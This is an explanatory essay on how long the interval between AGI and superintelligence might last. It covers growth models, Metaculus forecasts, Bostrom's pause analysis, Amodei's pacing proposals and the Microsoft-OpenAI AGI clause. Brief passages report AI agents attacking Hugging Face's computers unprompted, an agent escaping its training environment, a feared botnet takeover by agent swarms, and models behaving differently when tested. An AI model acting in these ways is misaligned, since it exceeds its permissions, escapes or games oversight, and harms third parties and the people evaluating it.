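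The second figure is closer to what the growth models need, because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic used its own AI models to rate the work, so the figure depends on those ratings. Even if 26% is accurate, it does not mean that research has become 26% faster. If AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks and people had to do the rest, Tadepalli's formula would limit research to about twice what the human researchers could do alone. The formula ignores the help AI gives people with the other tasks.

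OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The growth is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI adopted the tools than of how much they improved its research.

Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic survey in which staff reported gains of about 4 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

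Cunningham and colleagues used the highest of these productivity estimates to test whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their calculation has three parts:

1. A gain of one point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
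3. Each point therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive to pay for the next one.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The loop needs 15% a point, which would have made research about nine times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the loop was probably even weaker.

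Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is very rough, and one input could reverse the result. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. The tenfold estimate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of improvement, and they expect later models to add more per point than earlier ones did. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

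The pace of AI progress shows no clear sign of an explosion yet. The best score on the ECI has kept rising at much the same rate since September 2024, while AI's part in research has grown enormously. Naam found that reliable performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has improved slowly. AI may still be helping, since progress might have slowed without it if ideas have become harder to find. But any speed-up from AI has so far been too small to stand out from the trend.

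### Research that speeds up only part of AI

An acceleration could also be real but limited to some parts of AI development. AI may become extremely good at improving programs whose speed a computer can measure, while other parts continue as before. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI makes the first process free, training still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It ends when the part that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the remaining cost.

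Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed for the loop in which AI improves AI. AI could therefore become vastly superhuman at AI research and mathematics while its other skills improved at their usual pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than all its skills accelerating. The narrow skills could eventually help improve the others, for example if AI discovered a way to learn new jobs from very few examples.

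AI research done by AI could cut years from the interval between AGI and superintelligence if it speeds up progress on the last skill to become superhuman. If that skill depends on slow experience in the outside world, an explosion in AI research could begin and end before the first AGI arrived, and the interval might be almost as long as it would have been without the explosion.

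## What forecasters expect, and whether the interval has already begun

In the growth models, the interval between AGI and superintelligence could be less than two years or nearly twenty, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well. Forecasters weigh the same evidence and give specific estimates. Most estimate when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, but a few hundred people have forecast the interval directly.

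### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus is a website that combines public predictions of future events into a community forecast. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a question by the user casens, covers the time from the first "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. By 26 October 2026, 357 people had answered it. The median was 28 months, and the middle half of the community forecast ran from 8 to 117 months.

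The table shows how the forecast has changed. The dates for weak AGI come from another Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user called Anthony. The last column adds the two medians.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI (median) | Months to superintelligence (median) | Middle half | Sum of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | October 2027 | 42 | 12 to 142 | April 2031 |
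| July 2025 | May 2027 | 30 | 8 to 120 | October 2029 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 33 | 9 to 135 | July 2030 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 28 | 8 to 117 | January 2030 |

The median was 48 months in October 2024, so most of the fall came between then and July 2025. Forecasters have barely changed their estimates since, despite the advances in AI in 2026.

Very few forecasters expect superintelligence to follow AGI at once. In July 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 1.2% chance that it would arrive within a day of weak AGI and a 12.1% chance that it would take more than 50 years. The chance that it takes a year or less is much higher, at about a third if the probability in the latest forecast is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the published figures. Aschenbrenner's estimate of roughly a year is therefore shorter than the median but well within the range that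 these forecasters take seriously.

### What the two milestones require

"Weak" is a fair name for the starting point. In an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single program had to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Prize.
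2. Score at least 90% on Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
3. Do as well on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, as a student at the 75th percentile.
4. Learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

A program could pass all four tests and be no good at anything else. The rules also allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, so a very capable program could fail on a technicality, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably been trained on more than that.

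The finishing point is far more demanding. Metaculus counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Its examples include scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, psychotherapy, cooking and professional sport. The AI may design robots or other programs to do the work, and it gets up to seven days to learn or invent an ability it lacks. This is an "at or above" definition that compares the AI with individuals, on physical as well as intellectual tasks. The AI doesn't have to outdo a whole research field, as it would under Genewein and colleagues' definition.

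The 28 months therefore run from an AI that can do a school maths paper to one whose robots could play in a top football league. If AGI instead means an AI as capable as a competent office worker, and superintelligence means one as capable as a brilliant scientist, the interval is a different one and could be much shorter.

Matthew Barnett, in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked Metaculus forecasters about a "superintelligent oracle", an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world. In December 2024, the median wait for an oracle after weak AGI was 20 months, compared with 42 for a superintelligence that can do everything. By late October 2025, the figures were 22 and 33. Forecasters apparently still expect AI to become superhuman at answering questions before it becomes superhuman at acting, but by a smaller margin.

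The upper quartiles of those forecasts are odd, though. In October 2025, they were 159 months for the oracle and about 135 for the full superintelligence. An AI that can do everything can also answer questions, so the oracle shouldn't take longer unless it has to give better answers than the full superintelligence does. The most likely reason is that the two questions attracted different forecasters, 240 for one and 332 for the other.

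### Whether the forecasts are consistent

Metaculus has a third milestone, the first "general AI system", which has to meet harder tests than weak AGI. In the forecast of 26 October 2026, its median date was 8 November 2030. Forecasters put weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2030. They therefore appear to expect superintelligence ten months before a general AI system, even though any superintelligence should surpass such a system.

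Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question, lists the tests a system must pass. It must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it, using images and audio as well as text. On a broad set of exam questions, it must average at least 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt and, given suitable robotic hands, be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, Metaculus had dropped the 75% minimum and kept only the 90% average for the exam, so a high score in one subject can now offset a low score in another.

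The obvious explanation for the three-year gap between weak AGI and general AI is the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari. Robots are still poor at household work, so an AI might pass written tests years before it could put the car together. But this doesn't explain why superintelligence would come before general AI, because Metaculus' definition of superintelligence also includes physical tasks, and an AI that can build a robot to play football at a professional level can presumably build a model car.

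A better explanation is that medians don't add up in the way the calculation assumes. Take the three published points of each forecast, the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. If all the combinations are equally likely, superintelligence arrives on one of nine dates:

| Weak AGI arrives | After 8 months | After 28 months | After 117 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | June 2027 | January 2029 | June 2036 |
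| September 2027 | May 2028 | January 2030 | June 2037 |
| November 2029 | July 2030 | March 2032 | August 2039 |

The middle date of the nine is July 2030, six months later than the sum of the medians, because the long waits are much further above the median than the short waits are below it. The table also leaves out waits of more than 117 months, which have a one-in-four chance. Including them would probably push the middle date past November 2030, and the forecasts would then be consistent.

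However, this assumes that the length of the interval is unrelated to when weak AGI arrives. Slow progress would probably both delay AGI and lengthen the interval. If early arrivals always went with short intervals and late arrivals with long ones, only the three dates on the table's diagonal would apply: June 2027, January 2030 and August 2039. The medians would then add up exactly, but the forecasts would still conflict. The explanation may then be the same as for the oracle, since about 1,900 people have forecast general AI and only 357 have forecast the interval.

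The mismatch used to be much bigger. A year earlier, the sum of the medians was July 2030 and the date for general AI was June 2033, almost three years later. Some years before that, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about ten months after weak AGI, but general AI eleven years after weak AGI.

Ten months is also small compared with how much these dates move. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030. The median was June 2033 in October 2025, August 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and November 2030 last October. Anyone who quotes a Metaculus date for AGI should say when they looked it up.

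### Betting on superintelligence

Forecasters have little to gain by being right about a long interval. Metaculus keeps the question open until 2150 and has scheduled it to resolve in 2200, so someone who correctly predicts a wait of a century will not live to receive the points.

Offers to bet don't fully reveal what people believe about AI timelines. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers to bet $10,000 that Metaculus' question will not resolve with a superintelligence by the end of 2028. The author had approached some prominent people who worry about AI, without success, and suspected that they didn't believe in short timelines. A commenter replied that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be a disaster, and the winnings would be no use to them if it killed them.

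The effect on the odds is easy to work out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by the deadline, and an 80% chance of getting paid if it comes. Losing means paying up for certain, so the expected profit per dollar is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.08

At a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2028, the same bet loses ten cents on the dollar on average, so a person could believe in those odds and still be right to turn it down. The refusals are therefore weak evidence about what people believe, and a market price for superintelligence would probably be too low for the same reason.

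### AI researchers and other forecasters

AI researchers have predicted a slower transition than Metaculus forecasters. AI Impacts' 2022 survey asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty years. The median estimates were 10% and 60%.

High-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, is much closer to superintelligence than an AI that passes Metaculus' four tests, so the researchers should have given the shorter interval, but theirs was longer. This may be partly because "vastly better" is a higher standard than Metaculus' "as well as the best". The survey also predates GPT-4, and in later rounds researchers expected high-level machine intelligence sooner.

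A single median also hides how much researchers disagree. In a reanalysis of the surveys, which the forum post reports, Tom Adamczewski combined the answers about automating every task with those about automating every occupation. The median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. Adamczewski advises people to quote at least two points of such a forecast instead of the year in which it reaches 50%. Likewise, the Metaculus figure of 28 months sounds too precise unless it is given with its range of eight months to ten years, and the actual interval could fall outside that range.

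The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is much faster. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligence, all within months of each other in 2027. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario as exploratory and admits large uncertainty about the dates. Those months start from an AI that is superhuman at programming, not from one that matches ordinary people at most things.

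Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who is sceptical of fast progress, said in October 2025 that AI agents would take about a decade to work properly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI to blend into the economic growth of about 2% a year that rich countries are used to. On that view, AGI would not be followed by a sudden change that forecasters could date.

Most company leaders give a date for either AGI or superintelligence, but not both. In his notes on such predictions, the engineer Glenn Lockwood records that Demis Hassabis expected AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and that OpenAI said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. Subtracting one forecaster's date from another's is not a reliable way to estimate the interval, since these two predictions allow superintelligence to arrive in 2033, two years before AGI.

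### If AGI is already here

Some people think the interval has begun. Metavert's *AGI vs ASI* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in December 2025 that "we built AGIs" and that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He suggested the field move on to defining superintelligence. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Both men may be right, but they lead companies that benefit from the impression that AI is advancing quickly.

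Others thought AGI had arrived much earlier. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, called GPT-4 a weak, slow and amnesiac AGI. He also thought that Metaculus' general AI system, which must be able to assemble a model car, sounded more like a weak superintelligence than an AGI. By his definitions, the three years that Metaculus forecasters expect between weak AGI and general AI would be the interval from AGI to superintelligence.

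If any of these claims is right, people can simply count how long the interval has lasted so far:

| Candidate for the first AGI | Date | Months elapsed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, according to Matuschak | March 2023 | 44 |
| The systems Altman had in mind | December 2025 or earlier | At least 11 |
| The systems Huang had in mind | March 2026 or earlier | At least 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 |

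The table includes GPT-6 Astra because people cite results like its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when they say AGI has arrived, although that score depended on OpenAI's adapter.

Superintelligence has not followed, and even the leading models that Epoch AI tried in November fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. So if Altman was right, AGI did not lead to superintelligence within ten months. That rules out Bostrom's fast takeoff and Vinge's 100 hours for that AGI, and a one-year transition would have to finish by the end of December.

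The time already elapsed should also change the forecast of the time remaining. Suppose someone accepted the Metaculus forecast of the interval and then learned that the interval had begun in December 2025. Eleven months without a superintelligence would rule out the shortest 30% of the forecast. With the same logarithmic spreading as before, the median total would rise from 28 months to about 67. This calculation uses only the elapsed time, and a sensible forecaster would also consider how fast AI was improving. But someone who says that AGI is already here should normally expect a longer interval than someone who thinks it is still to come.

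People who expect a very short interval can reasonably reply that Altman and Huang were using a weak definition of AGI. An AI that Epoch AI wouldn't hire is plainly not Aguirre's full AGI. The months since December 2025 are therefore no evidence about how quickly superintelligence would follow full AGI, as one would expect from Cotra's point about watered-down definitions.

However, this reply rescues the claim only under a demanding definition of AGI, not a weak one. The statements that AGI arrived in 2025 and that superintelligence follows AGI almost at once can't both be true if AGI means the same thing in each. If a company makes both statements within a year, people could reasonably ask which definition it is using.

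The prediction market Manifold has tried to avoid choosing a definition by relying on its users' judgment. A monthly poll asks them whether weak AGI exists, specifying only that a weak system needn't manipulate the physical world. Manifold also has a market on whether its users will declare superintelligence achieved within six months of declaring AGI achieved. When that market opened, a third of poll respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus in February 2025. The market measures agreement among users more than AI capability. If users were slow to accept that AGI existed but quick to declare superintelligence, the measured interval would be short even if AI had taken a long time to improve.

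Metaculus might date the start of the interval in the past as well. Its early rules for weak AGI use the date when the successful system was first publicly described, even if the judges only decide later that it qualified. In the forecast of 26 October 2026, the lower quartile for weak AGI was 23 September 2026. Taken literally, this means forecasters gave a one in four chance that a qualifying system was already public by that September date. Some of that probability may come from people who made their forecasts long ago and never updated them. In July 2025 the lower quartile was 28 December 2025, and that date passed without Metaculus declaring that weak AGI had arrived.

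## What the interval changes in practice

Between AGI and superintelligence, people could test and correct AI systems, use AGI for safety research, pass laws, and adapt jobs and institutions. Some of these take weeks and others decades, so an interval long enough for one can be far too short for another.

### How much time each use needs

Testing and correcting AI is the quickest of the tasks that could be done between AGI and superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) divides the time after the first AGI is ready into phases by how fast safety work is likely to go. The work goes very fast for the first weeks or months, because researchers can experiment on the AGI itself instead of weaker systems. It stays fast for about another year, with help from advanced AI tools, then slows for several years as the easier problems run out. These lengths are rough guesses,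 and they assume a deliberate pause in development. If developers kept making the AI more capable while researchers studied it, some fixes might stop working.

An AGI could also do safety research itself, but people would have to decide which of its results to trust. Suppose 1,000 copies each write one paper a day, and a human expert needs a day to check one. A team of 100 experts would fall another 900 papers behind every day.

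Laws usually take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. But legislatures can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief act within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19.

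Jobs and institutions take longest to adapt. A nursing degree takes three or four years, and someone has to design the course and hire the teachers first.

| Use | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and correcting AI | A first round of tests and urgent fixes | Most of the quick gains Bostrom expects | Slower work on fundamental problems |
| Safety research by AGI | Many results that nobody has checked | People check and repeat the main results | Several generations of methods |
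| Laws | Emergency measures | A narrow law, if a draft already exists | Full legislation, treaties and later corrections |
| Jobs and institutions | Emergency payments | Short courses and temporary benefits | New degrees, careers and public services |

Preparation can move some of these uses to the left. A legislature that has already agreed what to do could act in a month, while one that starts from nothing might need most of the ten years. A law can also last too long. In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which could easily outlast the whole interval. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objecting that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years.

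### Years of progress per calendar year

The table counts calendar time, but a year in which little changes leaves people more room to act than a year in which everything does. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology:

speed = years of progress at the old human pace ÷ calendar years

Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how fast those fields would then advance compared with their average pace over the past 20 years.

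On the fast-takeoff view, physical technology hardly speeds up until AI is vastly superhuman, and then technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, which depends on automated factories, physical progress speeds up earlier and more gradually. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about extinction hold a third view, that there is no takeoff and AI either makes research modestly faster or just keeps it from slowing down.

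Physical work can lag far behind software. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and seven years to test on patients. If AI cut the design work to a day, the drug would still take seven years, so the whole process would be only about 1.3 times as fast. AI could speed up drug development further by choosing better drugs, so that fewer trials failed, but measuring patients' five-year survival would still take five years.

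Even if superintelligence soon follows AGI, its effects can therefore take much longer to arrive. If superintelligence came six months after AGI, while physical technology was still advancing at its old pace, people would have seen only half a year of technological change. Most of the changes would come later, as companies built the factories and laboratories. If the interval instead lasted five years, and physical technology made 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years of progress at the old pace in those years, people would live through 62 years of technological change before superintelligence arrived. Governments might find this harder to cope with than the six-month interval, even though they would have ten times as long.

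Cotra thinks disagreement about this speed is behind many other disagreements about AI. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI gives it weapons that are centuries ahead, but not if the lead gives it only slightly better batteries. The value of slowing down also depends on this speed. Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

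### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI may be a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this as the possibility that AGI's effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions.

The argument relies on the difference between inventing something and using it. A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe drugs needs a product that fits its records, permission from regulators, insurance, and staff who know when to overrule it. It would still need most of these with a cleverer AI. If they take 15 years to put in place, the hospital's patients may hardly notice whether superintelligence follows AGI after a month or after five years.

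However, AI could spread quickly even if it stopped improving, because it would keep getting cheaper. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They expect something like the industrialisation of mental work, with large effects on jobs and politics, even without further breakthroughs. But regulators and insurers would still have to accept cheap AI, so this argument is stronger for office work than for hospitals.

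Slow adoption also doesn't protect against people or machines that act without permission. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This could happen even if the owners of those computers hadn't adopted AI. The interval could therefore matter a great deal for computer security even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption in hospitals and law firms.

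### Bostrom's case for pausing late

The interval also depends on what people decide. A delay before AGI postpones both AGI and superintelligence without changing the interval between them, while a delay after AGI lengthens it. Bostrom argues in his paper that the later delay is usually more valuable.

The paper asks what would be best for people who are alive now. In its simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the chance of disaster is x, launching it immediately lengthens the average life if

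(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as the risk, x, is below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because the calculation assumes superintelligence would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people have to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. In a simplified example, one person in 40 dies each year, one year of safety work lowers the risk of disaster from 20% to 15%, and a second year lowers it to 13%.

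| Wait | Chance of living until launch | Chance that the launch goes well | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| One year | 97.5% | 85% | 82.9% |
| Two years | 95.1% | 87% | 82.7% |

The best choice is to wait one year. Waiting a second year makes the launch safer, but more people die during that year than the extra safety saves.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, so in many of his scenarios the best pause starts then and lasts for months or a few years. The pause comes after a system could be deployed but before it is deployed widely. In some scenarios, it is even worth hurrying to AGI so that the safety work can begin sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He deliberately does not define AGI and superintelligence precisely, since his argument doesn't depend on where the line between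 them lies.

Testing the AI during a pause can work better than fixing the pause's length in advance. In one version of the model, developers test the AI again each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the chance of disaster. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. But a system with a 95% risk fails 95% of the time. Developers should therefore launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures, though testing helps only if they are willing to act on the results.

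The main objection to longer pauses is that they delay the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that a successful superintelligence might save many of them. He adds that a pause could backfire if it came too early and made people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or if it moved the work to less careful developers. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause. If effective compute grew tenfold a year during a two-year ban on large training runs, the first run after the ban could use 100 times as much as the last one before it. A pause before AGI could then shorten the interval between AGI and superintelligence.

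Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would see extinction as a much greater loss, and so should accept longer delays. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Aguirre would stop before the point where Bostrom would pause. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build superhuman general AI and should instead develop "Tool AI", which combines narrow systems with general ones at the level of ordinary people and prioritizes guaranteed human control. By his definition, full AGI is at least as good as top experts, so he would stop at about the level where some other writers think superintelligence begins.

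Stopping where Aguirre proposes would give up the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects from studying a real AGI. But Bostrom's plan requires a company to hold back an AGI that it could earn a fortune by releasing. Anyone who thinks the company would release it anyway has a good reason to prefer Aguirre's stopping point.

### Calls and pauses in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI safer. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities for that time: running AI companies' operations more carefully, aligning AI with human intentions, understanding what happens inside models, and testing them better.

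Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from. Studying them to make future AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, although Amodei thinks today's models already justify slowing down.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, and that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most advanced models in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, had started examining its models and safeguards. Amodei had called in September for every leading company to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

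Two weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that slowing down was necessary. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

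A slowdown at Anthropic would now hold back more progress than it would have a year ago. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI's help. This is better evidence than the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index that AI research by AI has begun to speed up progress, but it covers only one company and only well-specified tasks.

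Amodei also wants a law to limit how quickly AI can improve AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version that lasts 14 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

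Unlike a single delay before AGI, a wait after every new model would also lengthen the interval. If three of the six generations came after AGI, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most six to nine months. That would hardly matter if the interval lasted ten years, but it could make a one-month interval several times longer.

### Competition

A company that slows down alone may only let its rivals overtake it. According to WPXI, Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Slowing down for an extra year or two would therefore use up the American lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants governments to seek an agreement with China, but admits that China might secretly break it.

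So far, companies have called for a slowdown while still releasing new models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release more advanced models. Amodei argues in defence that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that by racing ahead to set an example, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

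Slowing down may hurt companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. A share price can rise for many reasons, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. OpenAI, however, says its September pause did hurt it competitively.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft, its main investor, had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that Microsoft could lose some of these rights if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from making that declaration.

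The reported AGI test of $100 billion in profits was at least quantitative, but it measured earnings instead of ability. A price war could therefore have delayed the date the test was met, and a popular video app could have brought it forward.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the rules twice. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would declare AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032 regardless. A panel has less to gain than OpenAI, but its members would still have had to decide which of the many definitions to apply. The share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft still depended on the panel's decision.

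In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that these payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes that phrase to mean that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on whether it has achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the new agreement also ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI can license its technology to others.

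| Agreement | Who decides that AGI exists | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft can lose rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | An independent panel | OpenAI's payments end, but Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, because payments end by 2030 and the licence in 2032 |

The known terms of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI gave superintelligence no separate role. Under the original clause, Microsoft's rights to a model depended on whether it came before or after the declaration of AGI, so Microsoft might have had full rights to one model and none to a slightly better one a month later. Under the latest terms, Microsoft has a licence to whatever OpenAI builds before the end of 2032. If Metaculus's median forecasts are right, that would include both weak AGI and superintelligence.

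It is much easier to check whether a date has passed than whether AGI has been achieved, but a date stays fixed whatever happens. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and changed the whole economy, OpenAI would still owe Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030 or until its payments reached the cap.

### Rules about particular capabilities

A law can name the capabilities that worry people instead of using the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence." Amodei proposes that government agencies or licensed testers examine the most advanced models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model's capabilities exceeded a set threshold without matching improvements in safety, regulators could block its training or release.

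Such a rule suits AI's uneven abilities. Suppose a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon but can't plan a wedding. It isn't an AGI on any demanding definition, so a law that applied only to AGI wouldn't cover it, but a threshold for biology would. Whether superintelligence was two months or 20 years away would also make little difference to this rule.

Somebody still has to set the threshold, choose the test and decide what happens when a model passes it. Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no values. His proposed wait also applies to a model that is "much more capable" than earlier ones, and "much" would have to be quantified here, as it does in definitions of superintelligence. Tests can also fail, because a powerful model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

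OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and a limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. Projects below the threshold would have been exempt from licences and audits. With a yearly limit, governments could in effect choose how long the interval lasts. If superintelligence were 30 points above AGI on some scale and AI could gain at most 5 points a year, the interval would last at least six years.

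On 30 November 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on the limit. They would relax it as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They reason, as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

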